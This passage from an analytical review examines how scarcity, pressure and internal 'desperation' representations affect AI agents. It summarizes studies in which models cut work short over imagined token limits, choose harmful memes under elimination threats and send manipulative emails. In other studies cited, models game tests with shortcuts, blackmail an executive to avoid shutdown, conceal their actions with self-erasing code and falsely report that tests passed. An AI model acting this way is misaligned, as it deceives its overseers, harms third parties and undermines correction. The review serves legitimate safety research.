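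An agent that follows this rule will reason less and make more mistakes as its money runs out, even though its capacity hasn't changed. This is the incentive explanation applied to the agent's own computation, and it is the most natural explanation for why an agent that pays for its own tokens would economize.

Psychologists call this kind of behavior resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited computation. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that language models behave this way without training that rewards saving effort. The paper's test problems resemble working out which two switches on a panel control a light, given a record of which switches were on in each trial and whether the light came on.

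A model can solve these problems in two ways. It can test each pair of switches against all the trials, which requires it to track only one pair at a time. Or it can go through the trials and cross off every pair that a trial rules out, which requires it to track all the remaining pairs.

Crossing off pairs helps most when each trial rules out many of them. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs. Suppose eight switches are on in one trial and the light comes on. That leaves 28 possible pairs if the light needs both of its switches on, and 64 if it needs exactly one of them on.

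DeepSeek and Qwen models tested pairs one at a time when there were few switches and increasingly eliminated pairs instead when there were many. They made this change less often, or hardly at all, when the light needed exactly one switch on and each trial ruled out fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the effort and benefits of each method.

The study makes resource-rational behavior more plausible but does not test it under scarcity. No prompt stated a budget, and the models wrote more as the problems became harder. The number of pairs and trials explained only a modest part of the models' choice of method. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the reasoning may instead reflect how much a model can keep track of through attention, without any decision about where to direct effort.

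A small test in which money was actually short shows what happens when a model has to think less. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) gave models a three-round game with a starting budget of $1. A silver coin always pays $1. A gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and a player who runs out of money has to stop.

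A player with $1 is better off starting with the gold coin, even though its average payoff is zero. The player can lose only that dollar, while a win leaves $11 for the remaining rounds. With the best play afterward, the expected final balance is about $6.88 after starting with gold, compared with $6.50 after starting with silver.

With a prompt that allowed as much computation as they needed, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose gold. With a prompt to answer fast and intuitively, all three chose silver. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver even with the first prompt.

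The safe choice was slightly worse, but a model can reach it without working through the later rounds. The shortage was the same in both versions, so the instruction to think less changed the answer, not the shortage alone. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the results as qualitative, and a single gamble is weak evidence about other decisions. Still, the instruction made models more cautious, whereas the threat of elimination in MemeEconomy made models choose harmful memes that could lose them karma. Shorter reasoning is therefore not an obvious explanation for the MemeEconomy result.

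### Acting on a shortage that does not exist

When an agent cuts corners because its budget really is short, it is hard to tell whether it is economizing sensibly or making a mistake. Cutting corners is clearly a mistake when the agent wrongly believes its budget is short, because the work gets worse and the savings weren't needed.

The best-known example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, an article for *Fortune*, reports that the AI company Cognition found that the model summarized its work and made quicker decisions as it approached what it estimated to be the end of its context. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room. Its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behavior context anxiety, but the name is not evidence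 that the model felt anything.

To remedy this, Cognition switched on a mode with a context of 1 million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, and the shortcuts stopped. The model still could not use more than 200,000 tokens, so the remedy seems to have worked by changing the limit the model was working toward.

This is good evidence that a wrong estimate drove the behavior, but it fits both the incentive explanation and capture. An agent that rations its tokens will relax when it appears to have more of them, and so will a person whose worry about money has gone away. The account comes from engineers' experience with a product and includes no counts or comparison runs. It also does not show what happens inside the model, though researchers have found a representation of desperation that is active when the token budget is low.

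Anthropic observed the same behavior in Sonnet 4.5. It reports that summarizing the older parts of the context was not enough to stop the model from wrapping up too soon, so its engineers had to pass the work to a new agent with an empty context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that the behavior was gone in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A behavior that disappears between model versions is more likely to come from training than from a limit that all transformers share.

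*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied context anxiety more systematically with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so 12 disks need 4,095. All the solutions fit within the tested models' limits. A panel of language models checked the reasoning traces for statements that the task was too much for the model, such as a claim that the solution would exceed its context.

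DeepSeek R1 gave up while citing a lack of resources in 66.3% of its failures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 73.4%, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 10.7%. Cognition had seen the problem in Sonnet 4.5 near the end of long sessions, a condition the puzzle did not recreate.

After adjustment for the model and the number of disks, traces with these statements were 15.3 points less likely to lead to a correct solution. Models that made the statements also overestimated how many tokens they had used by about 24%, whereas the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimates only after the models had finished, and the statements and the failures may both result from reasoning that was already going badly.

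Correct solutions that came with complaints about limits were 54% longer than those without. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the agent was trying to save tokens, which should have made them shorter. The length may have led to the complaints, since a model that has already written a lot has more reason to mention running out.

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on correct traces without such complaints. On puzzles with seven disks, a size not in its training data, the rate of complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34. The number of puzzles it solved rose only from one in 30 to two, so most of the failures at that size had another cause. With five disks, the model solved 25 of 30 puzzles, compared with 23 before training. A copy trained on all the correct traces, including those with complaints, solved only 14.

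More recent models also act as if space were short when it is not. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to replace old parts of their context with a summary while answering questions from a large collection of documents. When the prompt told them to wait until the context was 85% full, most did. Without that instruction, and with room for 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 40% of a 256,000-token context.

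Summarizing early can throw away information the agent needs. With contexts of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when software summarized the context for them at 80%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus showed no comparable loss. The test had only 90 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions.

Devoto and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, since Kimi K3's developers penalized the model for overly long runs. If they are right, the model learned a habit of saving tokens in training and continues it when there is no need, rather than being preoccupied with a shortage or calculating how many tokens it can use. A single sentence about timing was enough to change that habit, which fits prompt sensitivity better than a loss of capacity.

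In the clearest controlled test of a false budget, Nabi and colleagues told the agent it had a limit of 1,532 tokens but did not enforce it. The false shortage did not appear to harm the agent by making it give up early and repair fewer programs. It repaired 76.5% of them, compared with 73.5% when the prompt didn't mention a budget. In 121 of 544 runs, it kept going until it reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the stated budget, compared with 136 runs when no budget was stated.

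A false statement in the prompt therefore does not automatically produce context anxiety, because the agent has to act on the number, and this one mostly did not. Sonnet 4.5, which did take shortcuts, kept track of its limit but got it wrong.

In the toy shop, a researcher could tell the agent that it had almost no tokens left when it had plenty, then give it two unrelated tasks, one involving the full lease and the other comparing two dates, which takes one line. An agent that was saving tokens would skimp on the lease but get the dates right, because a wrong answer about the dates would be no shorter than a correct one. If it also got the dates wrong more often than after an equally long calm passage, saving tokens would not explain those extra errors.

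## Do agents under scarcity neglect what lies outside their goal?

Agents that must hit a target to survive often treat others worse, but this doesn't by itself show neglect. Tunneling predicts that an agent under scarcity stops attending to things it would otherwise deal with. An agent could also notice a problem and decide to ignore it, or notice it and leave it out of its written reasoning. Most published experiments record misconduct, which is consistent with all three possibilities, and the few results that help distinguish them lean against neglect. There is even less evidence for the other effect tunneling predicts, better focus on the goal.

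### Which part of the threat changes behavior?

In the meme market, MemeEconomy, the threat of elimination raised the share of harmful choices by 14.83 percentage points on average (95% interval 10.40 to 19.26). The pressure prompt had four parts: a higher karma target, the elimination rule, an invented history of losing rounds, and language that blamed the agent. Sakib and colleagues added the parts one at a time for three of the ten models. The table shows the change in the share of harmful choices relative to the calm prompt, in percentage points. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

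| Pressure prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher target | +6.7 | +9.6 | +11.5 | +9.3 |
| Elimination rule added | +16.7 | +34.6 | +36.5 | +29.3 |
| History of losses added | −2.8 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +14.4 |
| Blame added | +6.7 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +17.6 |

The elimination rule made the biggest difference. Scarcity theory would also predict more harmful choices from an agent that appeared to have fallen behind, but adding the history of losses halved the average effect. When all ten models competed in a tournament, they chose harmful memes about as often when their karma was below the median (37.8%) as when it was above (37.2%). The agents seem to have responded to the elimination rule regardless of how large their shortage was.

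One result appears to contradict this, but it mixes the effect of losing a post with differences between models. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes in 63.3% of the rounds that followed the removal of a post, compared with 34.5% of other rounds, as if losing a post had made them reckless. But each harmful meme had a 30% risk of removal, so models that post them often, such as Gemma3-27B, which chose them 91.7% of the time, account for more of the rounds that follow a removal.

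The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The full pressure prompt raised GPT-5.1's harmful choices by 21.7 points in the main experiment but by 6.7 in the breakdown. For Gemini 3 Flash, the increase was 18.7 points in the main experiment and 34.6 in the breakdown. In a further experiment with matched events and random seeds, the elimination rule added 9.2 points, compared with 20 in the table.

Small samples may explain the swings. Sakib and colleagues report using 98 events, but GPT-5.1's percentages in the main experiment are exactly what 23 rounds would produce, with 9 harmful choices under the calm prompt and 14 under pressure. If there were only 23 rounds, the second-largest effect in the study is a difference of five choices. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because all ten models shifted in the same direction, which would happen about once in 500 tries if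 pressure had no effect.

### Missing the harm or not mentioning it

Sakib and colleagues conclude that pressure changed the models' preferences rather than their perception. Part of their case is that the models still understood the material. In each round, the agent wrote down its beliefs about the event, the audience and the memes, and the researchers scored how well these reflected the news article and discussion it had just read. Scores averaged 65.5% under the calm prompt and 65.4% under pressure across the ten models. In the five models they checked, the beliefs were no shorter under pressure (763 characters, compared with 749 under the calm prompt). The models' choices also shifted immediately.

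This is consistent with tunneling, which predicts that an agent will keep attending to the event and the audience because it has to understand both to earn karma. Harm lies outside that goal, and the models acknowledged it for 53% of the 92 test memes in the market under pressure, compared with 88% when they judged the memes alone.

Neglect would produce this result, but so would models registering the harm as usual and writing about it less, and the measure cannot separate the two. Software searched the belief text for about 30 words and phrases, such as "edgy," "risky" and "removed," and counted matches even inside longer words, so "bank" would count because it contains "ban." The results agreed only moderately with the majority verdict of three language models that read 130 of the beliefs (κ = 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

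A better test kept the events, random seeds and pressure the same but had the model advise a client instead of investing for itself. If agents chose harmful memes because they overlooked the harm, they should choose fewer of them when they mention harm more often. But averaged over three models, advising raised acknowledgment of harm by 12.6 points and harmful choices by 9.1. Gemini 3 Flash named a concern in 4 of its 9 harmful choices when it invested for itself, and in 11 of 16 when it advised. Apparently, whatever kept the models from mentioning harm did not cause their harmful choices.

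That test has weaknesses too. Warning a client about risks is part of an adviser's job, so the extra mentions may not reflect extra attention. The test used only 33 events, and GPT-5.1's acknowledgment rate hardly changed, going from 8 of 11 as an investor to 9 of 12 as an adviser. Its 73% rate as an investor under pressure was also well above the 43% in the main experiment, and that gap is larger than any change the test found when a model switched from investing to advising.

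The agents also kept responding to the risk of removal. When the researchers lowered the stated risk from 30% to 20%, four models chose harmful memes 8 to 17 points more often under pressure, while their choices under the calm prompt moved by 3 points at most. A model that had stopped noticing the risk should not have become more sensitive to it. But the increase to 50% had not deterred them, so they were sensitive, at most, to a decrease in risk.

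Agents may have been reasonable to stay silent in some cases. The researchers manually reviewed 380 of the choices they had counted as harmful and judged 228 to be merely edgy. Agents raised a concern about 40.8% of those and 59.2% of the other 152, so they still distinguished to some extent between memes in poor taste and memes that could hurt someone.

A change in reporting looks more likely than a failure to notice, but the case is not strong. For a more direct test, a researcher could interrupt the agent just after its choice, while the pressure was still in its context, and ask whether the meme was harmful. If it said yes as often as it does outside the market, the information was available to it when it chose. The researcher could run the same test in the toy shop by asking the agent, right after it passed over the magnet complaint, whether any recent email had reported a dangerous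 toy.

### Low stock and dishonest emails

Li and colleagues deliberately tested the scarcity prediction in the vending machine simulation, citing the 2012 experiments by Shah and colleagues as a reason to expect worse conduct from agents that are running out of stock. In each of 20 simulated years, competing agents, usually four, ran businesses at the same location and could email one another. The researchers collected 2,583 emails from 13 models. A language model sorted the emails, and software checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Of these emails, 12.6% counted as misaligned, and about two thirds of those contained a false claim.

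The researchers counted an agent as short of stock when its inventory was in the lowest quarter for that run. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the agent was short of stock (95% interval 1.09 to 2.29). An agent that misleads others in 12% of its emails at other times would do so in about 18% when stock is low. The result was similar when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, at 1.51 (1.02 to 2.24), so it does not simply reflect dishonest agents running short more often.

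The association weakened when other language models sorted the emails, to 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.31 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and both intervals were consistent with no effect. It remained significant for emails that at least two of the three judges had flagged, but was only 1.10 (0.71 to 1.70) for those that all three had flagged. Falling revenue, which is also a form of scarcity, had no detectable effect (0.85, 0.28 to 2.45). Only 196 emails came from agents with enough sales history for that test, so it could have missed a large effect.

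Li and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was instrumental, with agents misleading others to get stock, or attentional, with agents too busy to check their facts, which would be closer to tunneling. Their breakdown by type of email favors the instrumental explanation. If agents had been too busy to check their facts, false claims should have become more common, but the odds ratio for those was 1.07 (0.70 to 1.63). Nearly all of the increase came from manipulation (odds ratio 8.61, 2.60 to 39.15), such as inventing urgency or presenting unfair terms as generous, which is a way to get something from a competitor. However, the researchers call the breakdown exploratory, the interval for manipulation is very wide, and the judges agreed less on manipulation than on any other category.

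The agents were careless with facts in general. Software could have checked at least one claim in 755 of the emails, but agents made a relevant check just before sending only 20.5% of those emails. All 137 false claims about payments came from agents that had read the payment records at some point, and 73% came from agents that had read them within the past simulated day. The lack of any clear link between low stock and false claims suggests that scarcity did not cause this apparent neglect of available information.

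Low stock also changes what an agent has to write about. An agent with full shelves can discuss prices or ignore its competitors, but one with empty shelves has to ask them for help, and a request offers more openings for manipulation than a price list. Tho Pesch and colleagues found the same problem in the slingshot game, where poor players far more often had to decide whether to borrow. Li and colleagues measured the share of emails that were misaligned, which controls for how many emails an agent sends but not for what kind.

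These agents' instructions told them to run a profitable business and contained no rules on honesty or other conduct. The study is therefore informative about how agents pursue a goal under scarcity, but it does not measure whether scarcity makes them neglect a duty they would otherwise have carried out.

### A reserve that refills too slowly

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) isolated scarcity more cleanly by changing a single number. In each run, four copies of a model managed their own electricity for 24 rounds. Each copy had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours to store but needed 10 at night, which left it 2.75 short. It could draw the difference from a shared reserve that started with 30 kilowatt-hours, held up to 60 and refilled fastest when half full.

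The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own service running for as long as possible and warned it that heavy use of the reserve could reduce later supply for everyone. The agents could not communicate. The main conditions differed only in how fast the reserve refilled. The table gives the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it refills fastest, as a share of that level, over ten runs per model.

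| Fastest possible refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Together, the agents were 11 kilowatt-hours short each night, so the reserve ran down whenever it refilled by less than that. With the slowest refill, the agents almost emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. They then had to buy electricity from the grid, and they made more than 90% of those purchases in the second half of the run. They had covered their immediate needs at the expense of later ones, much as poor players did when they borrowed shots.

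However, the same pattern would appear if scarcity had no effect on the agents. If each agent always took exactly the 2.75 kilowatt-hours it lacks, the reserve would grow at the fastest refill rate and stay level at the second fastest. At the slowest rate, it would run out in the tenth round under the published refill formula, even without wear on the reserve. The real agents emptied it later, between rounds 14 and 20 on average. They were somewhat more careful than agents that always take the same amount, so the drained reserve does not show that scarcity narrowed their attention.

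The researchers calculated that a planner with the same options could have kept the reserve healthy, so the depletion was avoidable. They list limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate as possible causes, and say the experiment does not distinguish among them. Setting the models to reason more cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help the other two. Shallow reasoning may have been part of Gemini's problem. If scarcity caused the shallow reasoning, the agents should reason less when the reserve refills slowly than when it refills fast, and testing that requires a separate comparison.

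### Does scarcity improve the work itself?

Studies of misconduct usually don't measure the focus gain. The financial agent in *Survive at All Costs* did its job well in normal conditions and cheated under threat of dismissal, but the cheating doesn't show whether the honest part of its work improved. Testing for a focus gain requires measuring how well the agent handles the scarce resource.

MemeEconomy allows such a check because its agents were short of karma. Under pressure, the models' average score for matching memes to communities rose from 50.1% to 55.9%, but their average return over a run fell from 304% to 247%, and six of the ten models earned less. GPT-5.1's return dropped from 351% to 55%, largely because the market removed so many of its posts. Returns varied widely, with Gemma3-12B's rising from 166% to 421%, so the lower average is only weak evidence of a loss.

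*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) comes closest to measuring both halves of tunneling. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 worked on nine real debugging and code review tasks in a program of about 3,000 lines. WUJI counted the problems mentioned in the task separately from those the agent found on its own, which roughly correspond to what lies inside and outside the tunnel. The threatening prompt told the agent that it would lose its job if it was passive and that a better performer would replace it if it fell short. The trust-based prompt expressed confidence in the agent and gave it a five-step debugging method. The table gives averages from five runs through all nine tasks.

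| | No added prompt | Threat | Trust and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the investigation | 27.6 | 30.8 | 48.0 |
| Problems mentioned in the task | 30.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Other problems found | 38.6 | 42.4 | 48.2 |

Tunneling predicts that the threatened agent will find more of the first kind of problem and fewer of the second. The agent found slightly more of both, and the differences were well within what chance could produce. These results are too weak to support WUJI's conclusion that fear does nothing to motivate AI agents. With five runs, the test used for the threat's effect cannot produce a p-value below 0.06, however large the effect is. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the threat could have made the agent find around six fewer of the other problems or 14 more. The threatening prompt also told the agent to exhaust every option, which may have offset any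 tunneling.

The benefit of the trust-based prompt is clearer, but it may come from the debugging method rather than the trust, since WUJI did not test the two separately. An earlier comparison in the same paper, with one run per task, reported a bigger benefit, with 51 unmentioned problems found compared with 32. Those figures are hard to rely on because the paper lists only 33 problems, mentioned and unmentioned combined, for the agent that supposedly found 51 unmentioned ones.

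A tight budget is a more literal shortage than a threat. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a budget and a menu of tools with prices, including 18 units for a search of local documents and 260 for a deep research tool. They compared budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units on 72 questions that a cheap search could answer. All three models spent less when they had less, but two still overspent the budget of 90, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 116 units and Claude Sonnet 122. Gemini also wasted less under the tighter budgets, buying unnecessary deep research on 19.4% of the questions with the largest budget and on 1.4% with the other two.

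Another set of 115 questions required the deep research tool, and answering one took about 322 units of budget in all. GPT-5.4 rarely used the tool even when its budget was large enough, doing so only once with 370 units and three times with 644. With 202 units, it never used the tool. Without the larger budgets for comparison, a researcher could easily have blamed scarcity for a failure it did not cause.

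Other agents seem to barely adjust to their budgets. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy hardly changed. It used less than half of the smaller budget, so searches weren't really scarce in either case. The paper also reports that agents did better when they had help tracking their remaining budget, because they adapted their search to it. This is the most encouraging sign that knowing a limit may improve focus, but Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit in their program-repair experiment.

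An agent can focus on a shortage only if it can track it, and many agents do this badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents estimate at each step how much more of their budget they would need. The agents' skill at this correlated only weakly with their performance on the tasks (r of about 0.35). In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini exceeded its budget on 32.8% of tasks despite explicit feedback about its costs.

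The clearest improvement under anything like scarcity comes from older models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put a sentence about rewards, punishments or other incentives before more than 1,300 varied tasks and tested five models, including GPT-4o. Most of these sentences had mixed effects on the quality of the models' work, but in four of the five models, the threat of losing money raised scores for performance and effort more than the promise of earning money did. The threat also made the answers longer.

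A language model did the scoring and may have preferred longer answers, and the comparison prompt had no sentence in place of the threat. Even if the improvement is real, each model had only one task, so the experiment could not show whether the extra effort made it neglect anything else.

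## Does an internal state carry the effect of pressure?

Some language models have internal representations related to desperation, and researchers can change how often a model cheats by strengthening or weakening them. This is the best evidence so far that something inside a model carries the effect of pressure. But scarcity theory also requires the state to take attention or capacity away from other things, and no experiment has shown that.

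### A direction for desperation

In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats part of the study on another model and describes the method step by step.

The original researchers chose 171 words for emotions. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. When a model reads a story, every layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The researchers averaged these over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all 171:

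direction for "desperate" = average over stories of desperation − average over all the stories

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns had nothing to do with emotion.

Comparing the resulting direction with the model's activations shows how active it is at a given token. Steering, which adds the direction to the activations, tests whether it affects behavior. If the direction merely accompanied cheating, adding it should not make the model cheat more.

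The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* describes a case of real scarcity. The "desperate" direction became active when Claude recognized that it had used up much of its token budget. Claude then reasoned that it needed to be efficient and went on with the remaining tasks. The same model also showed context anxiety, so the direction might be part of the cause of that anxiety. But a single example cannot establish this, and economizing was a sensible response.

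The evidence of causation comes from other tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes one in which Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose as attempts failed. Claude eventually used a mathematical property shared by all the test cases to write a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Steering toward desperation increased this kind of cheating, and steering toward calm reduced it.

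Steering had the same effect on blackmail. An early version of the model, working as an email assistant that was about to be shut down, blackmailed an executive in 22% of tests. Steering it toward desperation raised that rate, and steering it toward calm lowered it.

These results show that the direction can push a model toward drastic acts. They don't show tunneling, because the researchers did not measure what the model overlooked. They don't look much like a bandwidth tax either, because with added desperation Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

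### How long the state lasts

The father in the earlier example is still thinking about the rent when he helps with fractions. But Claude's emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current context and do not maintain a persistent emotional state, as *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) summarizes the finding. The Decoder adds that when Claude writes a story, the directions follow the character's emotions for a while and may then return to Claude's own situation.

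A shutdown warning could therefore activate the "desperate" direction while the toy shop agent reads it, but the direction could be inactive while the agent reads the lease. To work like a preoccupation, the state would have to stay active while the agent reads the lease, or leave behind something that affects how the agent handles the lease.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found that an internal state can still have an effect after the steering that induced it stops. Models first wrote short passages about two meaningless "zones" without any steering. They then reprocessed the finished text while the researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant direction only over the passages about one zone. Finally, with the steering off, the models chose a zone to continue in.

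The text was the same in every condition, so only the model's cache of intermediate results could carry the difference. In five of seven open models, the choice shifted toward the steered zone when the direction was pleasant and away from it when the direction was unpleasant. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

This result falls short of showing preoccupation. The steering shifted the models' predictions about a person who had never visited either zone by about as much as it shifted their own choices. The models seem to have formed a good or bad association with a place, whereas a worried person carries the worry from one task to another. The researchers also induced the state artificially. In ordinary use, any trace left by the shutdown warning would disappear if the warning were deleted and the model processed the remaining text again.

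### Desperation or running out of options?

Peiris questions whether the directions represent emotions. Desperate people in stories are also running out of options, so a direction built from those stories may track the situation rather than the emotion, including how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. It would then correlate with emotion words only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering would work as long as the correlation held, and the model would behave as agents in that situation usually do in its training data. This reading is close to the explanation that models imitate how people behave under pressure.

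Peiris's evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. In one set of tests, steering toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering toward negative ones made them less common. Steering toward personality traits such as perfectionism also made them less common. Peiris suggests that both the negative emotions and the traits moved the model into a situation that calls for care. In another set of tests, desperation, a negative emotion, rose before the model cheated.

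She also discusses the model's attempt to prove something unprovable. Desperation rose while the model made genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. It rose briefly when the model doubted that approach, then gave way to hope and satisfaction as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction hard to explain as an emotion here because the model had achieved nothing. But a person who believes a bad proof is also satisfied with it, so this episode does little to help us choose between the two readings.

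Peiris has a better argument from a result in the original study. Adding desperation and removing calm both made Claude cheat more, but its text could stay composed when desperation was added and filled with outbursts in capital letters when calm was removed. Cheating can therefore increase without the text becoming more emotional. A defender of the emotional reading could reply that desperate people sometimes hide their desperation. Peiris complains that this reading is hard to refute if it can assign a different emotion to every kind of misconduct, but a theory that can assign a different situation to every kind has the same problem.

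Peiris proposes separating them by measuring the emotion directions in episodes where the model hid what it had done, once with code that erased itself. Anthropic analyzed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many narrower features without starting from a list of emotions. It found active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but the report gives no emotion measurements for the same episodes. If activity along the emotion directions stayed flat there, something else would have to be guiding the model. Peiris would also run the autoencoder on the failed tasks to see whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises.

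Her dispute with Anthropic matters more for monitoring than for the scarcity analogy. Developers who watch only for desperation could miss a model that calmly conceals something. A representation of having few options left would support the analogy at least as well as one of desperation, since the theory is about shortage. On either reading, the analogy also requires that the state cause a loss somewhere else.

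### What open models show

No direct reply to Peiris seems to have appeared, but several groups have looked for the same directions in models that anyone can examine. Hollowell found a similar arrangement of emotions in Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Its main axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. Neither study tested steering. Hollowell also found much of the arrangement in Gemma's fixed representations of single tokens, before any layer had processed the text, so part of it reflects what the words mean.

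*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found that steering changed the emotional tone of small models' writing in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. This does not show that steering can change what an agent does under pressure.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the question Peiris raises. It built a direction called task badness from 1,774 short narratives about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. The writing instructions ruled out emotional words, and none of the narratives involved cheating. The direction became more active as a message reported more failed tests, leveling off at about ten. Increasing the number of seconds in the same message did not have the same effect.

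They then gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so it could pass them only by cheating. Over the ten turns before a run's first cheat, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It barely changed in runs without cheating. After the cheat, it fell to 0.8%. In runs that kept failing without cheating, it was still 5.6% at the end.

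To test causation, the researchers subtracted various directions at the same strength on a task where Qwen normally cheated almost every time.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| A task being impossible | 80% |
| A hard task going well | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |
| Task badness, remaining part only | 70% |

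Most of task badness's effect on cheating came from its emotional part, meaning the part that 53 emotion directions can account for. This split can't settle the matter against Peiris, because she argues that emotion directions also pick up situations. Subtracting nostalgia also reduced cheating by 14 points, while subtracting a random direction had no effect, so some of the reduction may come from disturbing any emotion at all.

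What the model noticed is more informative for scarcity theory. On a second task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Qwen pointed out the contradiction in the tests as often as before, but stopped trying honest fixes sooner. Its scores on general tests of ability stayed largely stable at this strength, whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction. If a sense of failure used up capacity, adding the direction should have lowered those scores.

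Removing too much of the state was harmful. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the strength of the subtraction, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. Its score on grade-school math also fell by 5.8 points. The state seems to be linked to the model's ability to recognize failure.

*Breaking Bad* has clear limits. It tested only one or two tasks per model, and its steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a cheat. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs. Subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating.

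Evidence from a related direction also doesn't show narrowing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. Steering the model toward expecting failure made it recheck its work more often and try other approaches, while steering it toward expecting success made it correct itself less. If pressure worked by lowering the model's expectation of success, an agent in trouble would check the lease more carefully. But in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' measurements, the value axis is almost unrelated to task badness, so a struggling agent may have both kinds of state at once.

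### The silver traders

Most of these experiments start from an internal state and look at its effects. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) started from the wording of a request and looked for the state behind its effect. Gemma 3 12B played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on chats from a lawsuit over silver price-fixing. Its job was to serve clients, manage risk and make a profit.

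In each episode, a trader at UBS sent the agent 58 messages. Margolin scored how the agent traded after six requests for help moving the price, all made on days when it could trade. Moving the price far enough would trigger clients' stop orders, which buy or sell automatically at a set price, and cost those clients money. Margolin counted the agent as going along with a request if it traded in the direction the trader wanted, whatever its reasons.

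UBS's messages came in five versions. In the neutral one, UBS began by asking for help pushing the price of silver down. In the loss version, it added that both banks would lose money if the price stayed up, and in the blame version, it added that the agent was the one who had to change that. In the gain and credit versions, it promised profit and praise. Each version ran for ten episodes, or 60 scored requests.

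| UBS's wording | Went along by trading | Agreed in chat on days without trading | Named the misconduct in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| Loss | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Blame | 33% | 69% | 7% |
| Gain | 10% | 13% | 38% |
| Credit | 18% | 28% | 25% |

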